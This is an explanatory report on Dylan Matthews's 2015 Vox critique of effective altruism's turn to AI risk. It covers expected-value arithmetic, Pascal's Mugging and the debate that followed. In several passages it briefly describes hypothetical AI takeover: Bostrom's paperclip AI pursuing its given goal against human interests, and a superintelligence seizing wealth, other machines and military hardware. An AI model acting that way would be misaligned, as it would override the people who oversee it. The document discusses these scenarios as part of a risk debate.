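# Dylan Matthews's 2015 Vox critique of effective altruism's turn to AI risk

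## The 2015 conference and what Matthews wrote about it

Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) is an article by the American journalist Dylan Matthews about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good for the money or time spent. Matthews had attended the movement's main conference, and on 10 August 2015 he reported that several people there had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the threat from artificial intelligence (AI). Two days later, Boing Boing (2015) and Philanthropy Daily (2015) both repeated the phrase.

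Matthews feared that a movement with a good record of helping poor people and farm animals was sliding into speculation about a technology that nobody had built. People who worked on AI risk replied within days, and other critics made many of the same complaints over the following decade. Matthews (2026) wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had been wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would be hugely important.

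### Effective altruism in 2015

Before the conference, Matthews thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people", as he later put it. Bednets protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and cage-free commitments are promises by food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

The bednet recommendation came from GiveWell, the charity evaluator to which Matthews traced the movement's origins. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, former analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater, founded it to tell donors where to give. GiveWell studies which programmes against extreme poverty work and what they cost, then recommends a few charities that could use more money. According to HuffPost's preview of the conference, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*, donors sent $28 million to those charities in 2014.

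The appeal of global poverty charities was their low cost. Jeff Kaufman, a donor who spoke at the conference and published his talk as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), said that American government agencies will spend up to about $9 million to prevent one death, while GiveWell's very rough estimate for bednets was $2,300 per life saved. On those figures, a dollar spent on bednets saves nearly 4,000 times as many lives. The estimate for deworming tablets for schoolchildren was about $75 per year of healthy life, compared with a British health service threshold of around $50,000.

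With prices like these, some people concluded that they should earn as much as possible and give it away, which is called earning to give. HuffPost's example was Matt Wage, who turned down a postgraduate place at Oxford for a trading job on Wall Street and gave away more than $100,000 in his first year there, about half his pre-tax income. The organisation 80,000 Hours advised young people on such choices, and Giving What We Can gathered people who pledged at least a tenth of their lifetime income. Effective altruists took up the cause of farm animals by similar reasoning, because Americans kill more than 9 billion of them a year for food, nearly all raised on factory farms, and very little charitable money went to protecting them.

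Comparing two antimalarial charities is easier than cause prioritization, which means deciding which problems (poverty, animal suffering, AI risk) should get the next dollar or the next career. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conference series, wrote in *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015) that the movement had always included both, and that people who take cause prioritization seriously reach different answers.

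### How poverty could look like a rounding error

Such comparisons usually rely on expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A programme certain to save one life has an expected value of one life, while a gamble with one chance in a thousand of saving 5,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five. Anyone who ranks options purely by expected value would choose the gamble, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

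An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Effective altruists discussed pandemics, asteroid strikes, climate change and AI as existential risks. In this report, "AI risk" means the risk that AI systems more capable than people cause an existential catastrophe. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later, and these future people account for most of the lives that would be lost.

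In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Matthews wrote that about 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years and current trends hold, the total will be something like 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 percent of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea of existential risk, has made far larger estimates that allow for travel between solar systems and for computer emulations of human minds.

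This arithmetic compares population sizes but doesn't estimate how much a donation changes the odds of extinction, and without that figure nobody can say whether a dollar does more good there than on bednets. It also counts future people. According to Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015), Matthews complained that the AI camp presupposes that unborn people matter as much as living ones. Carey replied that the argument needs a much weaker assumption. If each of the next twelve generations is as large as the present one and counts for a tenth as much, together they still outweigh everyone now alive by 1.2 to 1. Discounting future people somewhat is therefore probably not enough to reject the sum, though giving them no weight at all is.

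### AI before OpenAI

In August 2015, most Vox readers had no AI system they could try that would have made the worry vivid. OpenAI did not exist yet, and nobody had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. Matthews recalled in 2026 that the case for concern had to rely on a priori reasoning and extrapolation.

Much of that reasoning came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, then a year old. Bostrom argued that AI might advance quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, and that this might produce a very powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. In his best-known illustration, engineers give a factory AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth, then much of the universe, into paperclips. The AI understands what its makers wanted but pursues the goal they gave it.

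GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published the same month as Matthews's article, is a useful overview of the field at the time because GiveWell's staff had neither founded the field nor were hostile to it. It cited surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person within 10 to 40 years. It also described how little funding the field had. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety charity that Matthews used as his example, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) described MIRI as the only organisation specialising in long-term technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting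 an AI system's goals to match human values.

### The conference

Effective Altruism Global ran from 31 July to 2 August 2015 at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, followed by events in Melbourne and Oxford later in August. The organisers' announcement, *Save the date for EA Global in August* (2015), offered a few hundred places at each event to a movement of several thousand people.

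On 1 August, Daniel Dewey moderated a panel on effective altruism, AI and "astronomical stakes", as he described it in *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI* (2015). The panelists were Musk, who had called advanced AI the "biggest existential threat" to humanity; Bostrom; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook; and Nate Soares of MIRI. Matthews called the panel the "most hyped event" of the weekend, a phrase that The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quoted in its summary.

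The rest of the programme was more varied than that billing suggests. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy, gave a featured presentation immediately before the AI panel. Nick Cooney and several others spoke about animals. HuffPost's preview listed a co-founder of GiveDirectly, which gives unconditional cash to very poor households in Africa, and a session by someone who had written a book on personal charisma.

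Kaufman argued in his talk for poverty directly against AI risk, showing how a committed effective altruist could disagree with the AI camp without mentioning tiny probabilities. He granted that AI risk was neglected, which effective altruists count in a cause's favour, but he objected to the lack of feedback. A charity that hands out nets can run trials and learn that it was wrong, whereas a group that proves theorems in the hope of making a future AI safe might win the respect of mathematicians and still be working on the wrong theorems, and "there's no way for us to find out".

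Matthews based his view that AI dominated the weekend on the marquee panel and his own conversations, most of which, he recalled in 2026, were about AI risk. Hutchinson and her colleague replied that people focused on AI were a minority, but they were describing the movement as a whole, so both accounts can be true. One reporter's conversations are weak evidence about several thousand people, but decent evidence about what the keenest of them wanted to discuss in the Bay Area that summer.

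Matthews came to the conference sympathetic to effective altruism. In 2013 he had written a favourable article about earning to give, *Join Wall Street. Save the World*, for the Washington Post. In the Vox piece he credited effective altruism with having "already saved lives" and praised its work on factory farming. Carey, who thought the article badly flawed, said that about half of his favourite journalism on the movement was by Matthews. Scott Alexander, whose blog post *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) became the best-known rebuttal, placed him "firmly underneath the effective-altruist tent". The article still seems to have bothered the organisers. Journalists could quote freely at the 2015 event but not at later ones, and Matthews says his article is the reason.

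### The charges

Matthews first attacked the argument from tiny probabilities. When he raised doubts about AI work, attendees commonly told him that even a minuscule chance of reducing the risk "still trumps global poverty", because so many future lives depend on it. Matt Ball's *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprinted Matthews's answer that one could use this logic "to defend just about anything". Matthews linked this reasoning to Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff seems to oblige you to accept an absurd offer. He also said that the probabilities were "literally just made up".

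Matthews also wrote that, "at the risk of overgeneralizing", people with computer science degrees had convinced one another that research in their own subject was the surest way to save the world. More broadly, he thought the movement's ideas had begun to reflect "the class position and interests" of its members. Carey disputed this, arguing that the leading figures had come to AI risk from several backgrounds, including philosophy in Bostrom's case.

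Matthews also suggested that safety work might backfire. He found it hard to think of ways to tackle the problem other than more AI research, which "might increase the likelihood of the very apocalypse this camp frets over". Carey objected that the field also included political work and forecasting, and that its main aim had long been to advance safety faster than raw capability.

Matthews's complaint about meta-charity had little to do with AI. A meta-charity raises money or recruits people for other charities instead of helping anyone directly. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since an hour spent recruiting two people as useful as you is an hour well spent. Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, told HuffPost that getting better at recruiting was "a major multiplier of the amount of good you can do". Matthews objected that "ultimately you have to stop being meta", or you get a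 movement that is "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people". Kaufman, a speaker at the conference, had raised much the same worry there, which makes it hard to dismiss as an outsider's misreading. He thought a movement built entirely for growth would not manage to turn itself into one built for helping, and he tried to split his own efforts evenly between the two.

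Finally, Matthews criticized the makeup of effective altruism, which he described as "very white, very male" and dominated by tech workers. Alterman had said something similar with pride, telling HuffPost that Google probably had more effective altruists than any other company in the world. Matthews argued that this narrowness was more than an embarrassment because it produced "very real intellectual blinders" that led to the fixation on AI.

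The Centre for Effective Altruism partly accepted these criticisms. Hutchinson and her colleague defended the movement's mix of nationalities, politics and social backgrounds, though they gave no figures on its membership. They agreed that it could improve and said the Centre employed someone full time to work on inclusivity. They also responded to the charge that effective altruists were self-congratulatory, writing, "There's some truth to this, and we should fix that."

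### His doubts about AI itself

Knowing who believes in AI risk, and why, cannot settle whether AI is dangerous. Matthews wrote very little on that question. Carey says that Matthews's reservations filled a single paragraph, and lists four of them.

Matthews expressed some uncertainty about whether AI of this kind is possible at all. Carey responded by citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put even odds on human-level AI arriving somewhere between 2035 and 2050. Expert surveys about a technology that does not exist are weak evidence for any particular date, but in 2015 they were enough to make it hard to dismiss the possibility outright.

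Carey responded to the doubt that intelligence would be enough to give a computer dominion over people. Carey argued that intelligence gave humans dominion over other animals, and that a superintelligent system could trade its way to great wealth, break into other machines and take control of military hardware. In the GiveWell overview, staff thought it possible, though unlikely, that intelligence well above the human level brings only limited advantages.

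Matthews suggested that AI could remain a tool that answers questions or analyses data, without becoming an agent that picks actions to reach a goal. The idea had a serious supporter in Karnofsky, who had argued that advanced tools might well come before advanced agents, and that this could change the strategic situation considerably. Carey did not really contest the point, but argued that a sufficiently powerful tool would let one person wield power over everyone else. That would be a reason to worry about AI, but a different one from the one in Bostrom's book.

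The remaining doubt was about what "friendly" should mean when applied to a machine. Carey conceded that this was an open question. He wrote that MIRI's researchers had taken an interest in it before and would probably return to it once the underlying mathematics had advanced. Of the four doubts, this one bears most on whether safety research can succeed, since it is hard to build something nobody can define. It is also the one Carey answered least fully.

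GiveWell's staff shared much of this uncertainty but drew the opposite conclusion. They said it was highly uncertain when advanced AI would arrive, how fast any jump past human ability would be, and whether agents would be needed at all. They argued that extreme uncertainty is a reason to prepare when the danger is plausible and the stakes are very large.

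## The argument from tiny probabilities and the replies of 2015

The calculation Matthews objected to comes from a 2013 journal article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, in which Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. A billion people living on Earth for another billion years would make 10^16 (a 1 followed by 16 zeros) lives of ordinary length. If people also settle space and most minds run on computers, he put the total at 10^52 lives or more.

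Bostrom gave the larger figure only a 1 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He then imagined cutting the risk of catastrophe by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. Each billionth is 10^-9 and a percentage point is 10^-2, so the cut is 10^-20. Multiplying 10^50 by 10^-20 gives 10^30 expected lives.

Bostrom instead wrote that the cut is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20 lives. That is too small by a factor of ten billion, so the error understates his own case. A reader raised this on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, and someone replied with the same 10^30. For the smaller, Earth-bound future, Bostrom correctly calculated that 10^16 lives times one millionth of a percentage point is 100 million lives.

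Matthews then understated the figure further. In a sentence that Philanthropy Daily reprinted, he wrote that a cut of about this size "can be expected to save 100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people. Bostrom had written a hundred billion *times* as much. Matthews's version comes to about 10^11 lives, a billion times less than Bostrom's printed figure and some 10^19 times less than the correct one. Neither error changes the conclusion, because 100 billion lives is still far more than any donor could save with bednets. But a calculation that can be off by a factor of 10^19 without changing anyone's mind isn't much of a measurement, which is close to what Matthews was complaining about.

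The calculation also doesn't show that poverty is a rounding error. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves. *Effective altruism is a big tent* took the hopeful view, arguing that relief from hunger and disease leaves people better educated and reduces conflict in the long run. On Bostrom's figures, a poverty programme that lowered the risk of extinction by 10^-40 would be worth ten billion lives. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so anyone who ranks AI work far above bednets on these grounds needs some other reason to think that AI work reduces the risk more.

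### The wizard and the decimal places

Matthews had two objections that need different answers. One was that the reasoning would also justify absurd choices. In a passage that Ball copied into *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, a wizard says that humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you multiply the tiny chance that he isn't by all the future lives at stake, paying him saves an expected 10^32 lives by Matthews's reckoning, so by this reasoning you should pay. Since paying is absurd, something must be wrong with the reasoning.

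Matthews credited this puzzle, Pascal's Mugging, to Bostrom, but it began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who posed it as an unsolved problem and did not recommend paying the mugger. Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the victim is Blaise Pascal. Pascal thinks 2,000 days of happy life are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he sets no upper limit on the value of additional days. The mugger therefore only has to promise enough happy days to outweigh Pascal's doubt that he will deliver them.

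Others had already used the puzzle against arguments about AI risk. Dylan Evans, in an essay for Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), remarked that it is easy to make the sums come out right if you invent billions of imaginary future people. Years later, Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, wrote a version in which a mugger much like Matthews's wizard draws on research about existential risk.

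The other objection was about false precision. Matthews imagined giving $1,000 to MIRI. If the gift lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by 10^-17, it saves an expected 10^35 lives. If it lowers the chance by 10^-65, it saves 10^-13 of a life, and the money would have been better spent on almost anything else. He had no faith that anyone could tell which was true. (Accounts of the article disagree about these exponents. Carey gave 10e-15 and 10e-50, and Alexander 10^-17 and 10^-66. Matthews's own products fit 10^-17 and 10^-65, so Alexander was out by one zero and Carey by rather more.)

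At GiveWell's 2015 estimate of $2,300 per life, $1,000 of bednets saves about 0.4 of a life. With 10^52 lives at stake, the gift to MIRI does better if it cuts the risk by more than about 4 × 10^-53. So a donor only has to know whether the reduction is larger than that, and needn't distinguish 10^-17 from 10^-18.

Suppose the donor has no idea which of Matthews's two figures is right and gives them even odds. The average is then half of 10^-17, because 10^-65 adds practically nothing, and MIRI comes out far ahead. It still comes out ahead if the donor gives the larger figure one chance in a billion. A reply in the comments under *A response to Matthews on AI risk* made the general point that uncertainty about a probability can be reduced to a single probability. This is mathematically right, so ignorance alone doesn't excuse the donor from the calculation. But the result now depends on a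 one-in-a-billion belief in a favourable number, multiplied by 10^52, so the best answer to the complaint about precision relies on the same reasoning that got the wizard his $10 in the mugging.

A donor can also discount speculative numbers. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains that the option that looks best has probably benefited from some mistakes, and that these mistakes can be larger when the option is more speculative. It is equally critical of people who use the silliness of one-in-a-sextillion arguments to dismiss all work on existential risk.

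### Alexander's tornado

Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex that nobody could honestly believe Matthews's smaller number. He described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sweeps him into the sky. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper falls on his corpse. It reports that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander put the tornado at 10^-12 per second, the meteorite at 10^-16, the bomb at 10^-15 and the rest at 10^-22, for a combined probability of 10^-65. Anyone who says that a donation has a 10^-66 chance of averting catastrophe must think this story ten times more likely than the donation succeeding. With the exponent corrected, the two are equally likely, which barely weakens Alexander's objection.

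In a follow-up on Slate Star Codex, Alexander criticized people who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who claimed to be that certain of their answers were wrong about 5 percent of the time. To justify that confidence, he wrote, you would have to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with predictions about technology and make at most one mistake. He accepted tiny probabilities when a good model supports them, as with the chance that a lottery ticket will win.

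This is a good argument against 10^-65, but it doesn't establish 10^-17, or any other figure, as the effect of $1,000. It also doesn't show whether the gift helps or harms on balance. A donor cares about the chance that the gift averts a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one, for instance by speeding up AI research, as Matthews feared. That difference can be negative even when neither chance is tiny, and no one in 2015 had evidence that ruled this out.

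Alexander also pointed out that asteroids raise the same question without any AI. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly well, and it is vastly greater than 10^-66. Such an impact would wipe out the same future. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the rate of "planet killer" collisions at somewhere between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that someone is watching for them. So a critic can't reject AI work merely because the case for it multiplies a small probability by a very large loss.

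Matthews could still fund telescopes but not MIRI without contradicting himself. The asteroid figure rests on a record of past impacts and a survey of nearby objects. A comment under *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* proposes treating a tiny probability as suspect when nothing robust supports it and it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The estimated effect of a gift to MIRI in 2015 was suspect by that test. Bostrom had already conceded much of this, writing that most existential risk may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities. But he denied that this makes the risk negligible, since a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

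### Likely disasters and unlikely rescuers

Rob Bensinger, replying for MIRI, rejected the premise that AI catastrophe was unlikely. MIRI's staff thought it highly probable if nobody acted to prevent it, and said they would put other urgent problems first if they thought it very unlikely. They did not want effective altruists to donate "just in case". Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky, who had written in 2013, "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". Yudkowsky argued that, with so many powerful technologies on the way, anyone worried about something with a tiny chance of deciding humanity's fate should be able to find something with a larger chance to worry about instead.

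Bostrom had also cited a much larger number in his 2013 article than the famous tiny probabilities. He wrote that people who had studied the matter typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent, but he warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

Part of the confusion came from the conference panel, where Bostrom had said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews and others apparently took him to mean that the cause as a whole was unlikely to succeed. Bostrom told Bensinger that he had meant the chance that any one listener would save the world, and compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential campaign.

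This clarification helps Bostrom but leaves a gap in MIRI's reply, because a high chance of disaster doesn't give anyone a high chance of preventing it. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagined that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. Although the chance of hell is 50 percent, you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Thornley argued that people working on AI safety are in a better position than the stranger, since few steps separate them from the politicians and company heads who make the decisions.

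Yudkowsky had anticipated the problem in the passage Bensinger quoted. He wrote that each extra dollar given to any large project raises its chance of success only slightly, and that this is harmless if the project as a whole has a serious chance. The reasoning becomes Pascal's Wager only when the whole route to a good outcome is very unlikely to work. This distinction is sensible, and it makes the argument depend on whether alignment research could work. Matthews had doubts about that, and MIRI's belief that it could rested mostly on hope.

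Matthews had picked a weak argument for AI safety, but its supporters did use it, even though MIRI had disavowed it. Carey complained that MIRI had rejected the mugging years earlier. A commenter under his post replied that Matthews never said otherwise and had attributed the argument to people at the conference. The commenter had been there and reported hearing it too. Bostrom had also published the argument in a journal. He introduced its most extreme conclusion with "One might consequently argue", but on the same page he took such considerations to suggest that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind.

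### A case that counts only the living

Carey's answer to the Pascal's mugging objection relied on a comparison with elections. Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, had first made the comparison in 2012 in the Overcoming Bias post *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer swings an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether volunteering is worth the time, but he had never heard anyone dismiss it merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

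The comparison with political campaigning is a good reply to anyone who objects to small probabilities in themselves. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never meet, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison is weaker evidence that AI safety work resembles a campaign. We can estimate from past elections roughly how often a few votes decide the result, and a volunteer at least knows which candidate the leaflets help. Carey tried to make up for the lack of such knowledge about AI safety by saying that people who are uncertain about Matthews's doubts should put their guesses closer to 50 percent. That may be reasonable when the question is whether human-level AI is possible, but not when it is whether $1,000 will prevent a catastrophe, which depends on several uncertain things all going the right way.

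In December 2015 Wiblin gave the example of someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within a hundred years, and a 30 percent chance that harder and earlier work could solve the safety problem. In the example, a team of five who spend their careers on the problem raise the chance of a solution by one hundredth of that 30 percent, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 10 percent chance of superintelligence gives the team a 0.03 percent chance of making the difference, or 0.006 percent for each member. This is about 1 in 17,000, well above the one-in-a-million level at which *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggests people might start to worry about muggings.

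Wiblin put no value on success, but his calculation can be taken one step further. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015. If failure would kill that many people, 0.006 percent of them is 438,000 expected lives for each researcher, without counting future generations. At $2,300 a life, saving that many people with bednets would cost about $1 billion. If Matt Wage kept up his Wall Street giving at $100,000 a year for forty years, he would save about 1,700 people. Wiblin's numbers would have to be about 250 times too high before Wage's career saved more lives in expectation than a researcher's.

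Wiblin made up the figures to illustrate a set of beliefs, and his only check on the crucial one was that five people would have increased the effort then going into the problem by about 20 percent. He accepted that the numbers could be far too optimistic. He also said there were strong arguments that nobody can predict whether today's work helps or harms, and strong arguments for leaving the problem until later. He complained that critics used the word "mugging" instead of making those arguments. His complaint seems right, because people can usefully argue about a factor of 250 but not about the gap between 10^-17 and 10^-65.

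### What philosophers have made of it since

Matthews treated the wizard as proof that the reasoning had failed. Philosophers later found that refusing to pay creates problems of its own. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 such trades, you have about one chance in 5 × 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and you will almost certainly die soon. To avoid this, you must either refuse some trade that offers a vastly greater reward for a trivial extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then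 A is better than C.

Hayden Wilkinson went further in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), arguing for accepting such gambles in principle. He showed that people who reject them can end up ranking their options differently depending on remote events that their choice cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient India. Although few readers will be persuaded to pay the wizard, the absurdity of paying is weaker evidence against expected value than Matthews supposed, because the alternatives are strange too.

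David Thorstad instead disputed the inputs. His paper *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* describes ways in which people have inflated the value of reducing the risk. One concerns how long humanity will last. Even Bostrom's modest figure of 10^16 lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of that, humanity would have to keep the average risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. People who worry about AI usually put this century's risk at thousands of times that. If the risk stayed at 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect to survive only four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five, which is a great deal of good but far less than 10^52 lives.

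Defenders reply that the danger may fall steeply once humanity gets through the present period, and that even a 1 percent chance of this restores very large stakes. One percent is an ordinary probability, so this reply is not a Pascal's mugging. But it makes the large stakes depend on a forecast of safety in the far future as well as a forecast of danger now.

On the danger itself, Alexander had cited a 2014 survey of leading AI researchers, whose answers, multiplied together, imply a few percent chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Prominent people in the field now give higher figures. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, a broader category than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in April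 2025 that the chance of AI taking over was 10 to 20 percent, but called this a wild guess.

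## The charge that the movement had lost its way, 2015 to 2025

Matthews also complained about the people making these estimates. He thought a crowd of tech workers should have been more suspicious of themselves when they decided that the world most needed computer science research.

### The charge of self-interest

Carey replied in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that people who worry about AI "can't win", because critics call them amateurs if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. He added that Yudkowsky had wanted to build an advanced AI before he switched to working on how to make one safe, and that Russell was already a professor of AI when he decided, during a sabbatical, that Yudkowsky had a point.

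Wiblin addressed the charge again a few months later. He wrote that the first people to worry were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists were, if anything, slower to be persuaded than people in related fields. Wiblin himself had been studying genetics and economics. Almost everyone he knew who was especially worried had first expected to do good in another area, such as poverty or farm animals, so they didn't need AI to feel useful. The belief wasn't flattering either, because in the early days nobody could see a clear path to a solution, and most believers thought they were unqualified to look for one. Many people who read the arguments became anxious and despondent.

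A commenter added that programmers make more money at ordinary companies than in AI safety research, so the convenient belief for them would be that the best way to help is to take a high salary and donate some of it.

These are good replies to the crude version of the charge, in which programmers talk up AI because it makes them important, but they don't show that the belief spread for good reasons. Gloomy beliefs can spread for bad reasons too, and Wiblin named a possible one: people throughout history have tended to think they were living at a decisive moment, and they have usually been wrong.

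Wiblin also argued that the charge couldn't work even if the facts supported it. If chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors were raising the alarm instead, nobody would find it more convincing just because they had nothing to gain. Many people had cited computer scientists' lack of concern as a reason not to worry. Anyone who dismisses experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant can't learn from anybody. Wiblin guessed that the first people to worry about nuclear weapons were close to the relevant physics, since no one else could have known enough.

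This refutes the idea that a computer science degree is a reason to ignore someone. But Matthews had written that the computer science majors had "convinced each other", which is a worry about whether they reached their views independently. A hundred people who reach a conclusion separately provide much more evidence than a hundred who got it from the same book and the same friends, whose agreement is closer to one opinion. Someone with this worry can still learn from experts, but will give a good deal of weight to those who came to the question from outside the group, such as Russell, and very little to the group's hundredth convert.

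The group really was small. In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander bet that more than a tenth of all living AI risk researchers had been to one friend's weekly dinner parties, where the table seated six. He was joking about the size of the field, but the joke is also a fair description of what bothered Matthews. Many effective altruists had arrived by the same route. In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, was the most common way of first hearing about the movement, at 20 percent.

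Wiblin's dilemma doesn't quite fit Matthews, who recalled that he had expected mainstream computer scientists to issue big joint statements if the danger were real, as climate scientists do. Outsiders could have passed that test. Still, if an argument's supporters are like-minded, that is a reason to be cautious about treating their number as evidence, but not to reject the argument. A commenter under Carey's post pointed out that many people in the poverty and animal camps had also started out in those causes, and that Matthews hadn't held it against them.

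### The "rounding error" dispute

Hutchinson and her colleague replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism and rejected the phrase "rounding error". They wrote that nobody could defend dismissing the suffering of people in poverty, but didn't deny that attendees had used the phrase.

Alexander offered a kinder reading of what such people might mean. He estimated that the world gave about $50 billion a year to fight global poverty and spent less than $5 million on AI risk. Someone who says that your next donation should go to AI may only be saying that AI deserves more than one ten-thousandth of the total. You could believe that and still want nearly all the money to go to the poor. This is a reasonable defence of the donor's choice, but not of the phrase "rounding error". People who used that phrase were comparing the total stakes, not the value of the next dollar, and were relying on the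 enormous numbers of future lives in Bostrom's calculation.

In his conference talk, *Why Global Poverty?*, Kaufman had placed existential risks on a spectrum, with risks like asteroids at one end and AI at the other. Scientists understood the asteroid risk fairly well, and governments already paid people to watch for it. AI risk was neglected but didn't offer the feedback he wanted. A donor would want something in between that governments neglected but that was understood well enough to show progress, and Kaufman didn't know of any good candidates.

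Five days after posting the talk, Kaufman published *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), which doesn't name Matthews but is addressed to people with similar worries. Kaufman thought that the advocates of AI work were wrong, though not obviously so. The disagreement depended on questions such as whether it matters morally to bring more people into existence, and whether anyone can make progress without good feedback. He then considered the movement's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. He argued that most people now giving to AI work would have spent the money on themselves if they had never heard of effective altruism. A few donors do switch from Oxfam to MIRI, but Kaufman thought that the people who join and give much more to poverty charities far outweigh them. He concluded that even a critic who considers AI research a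 complete waste should be glad that the movement exists.

That seems right about donations in 2015, although Kaufman gave no figures. It is less reassuring about the movement's attention or the careers of its most able members, because work on malaria loses anyone who would have done it but works on AI instead.

Alexander warned on Slate Star Codex that a critic could just as easily attack Matthews's own favourite cause, animal rights, by asking how anyone can worry about chickens while millions of families are trying to get by on the minimum wage. He borrowed an image from the writer Malcolm Muggeridge of a train whose passengers want to get off at different stations. Each time the engineer speeds through a station, the other passengers cheer because they expect to reach their own stops sooner, but the train then speeds through those too. Alexander feared that Matthews wanted to skip the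 existential risk station to reach animal rights faster.

The comparison is a good reply to people who think AI is too strange a cause for charity, because many people think the same about helping hens. It is a weaker reply to Kaufman's objection, because campaigners can find out whether a company has stopped buying eggs from caged hens, and MIRI had nothing comparable to check.

One commenter under Carey's post thought Matthews was right about how effective altruists treated poverty. The commenter wrote that poverty was "increasingly marginalised and dismissed", and that some of the effective altruists in the discussion might be missing this because the movement's rhetoric so often put poverty first. The commenter alleged that this rhetoric was often a deliberate way to attract recruits and then steer them towards existential risk or movement building. The commenter preferred poverty work,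 hadn't been able to attend the conference and declined to name the groups, so the comment is weak evidence by itself, though better evidence appeared later.

### Surveys and money

Alexander thought that Matthews had mistaken equal attention for dominance, because AI got as much attention as other causes at effective altruist events and almost none elsewhere. He pointed to the movement's 2014 survey, in which 77 of 813 effective altruists had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. He thought even this probably overstated the interest in AI, because websites about AI risk had done the most to publicise the survey. Of the thirty or so events on the California programme, he counted one on AI and two on existential risk more generally. The Melbourne programme had one item on either subject, the same number as it had on Christianity and effective altruism.

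The same survey also asked which causes people favoured and let them choose several. Poverty came first with 579 votes and AI risk fifth with 332, according to Gaensbauer's *What Cause(s) Do You Support?* (2015). About two in five respondents supported work on AI risk, which had a worldwide budget of a few million dollars.

A reader objected under Alexander's post that "taking over" describes a process. If a quarter of doctors came to believe in homeopathy, people would say it was taking over medicine, even though most doctors still rejected it. Alexander answered that he would bet on the opposite trend, because many of the earliest members had come from LessWrong and the movement had since broadened. He admitted that he couldn't check this with only one year of survey data.

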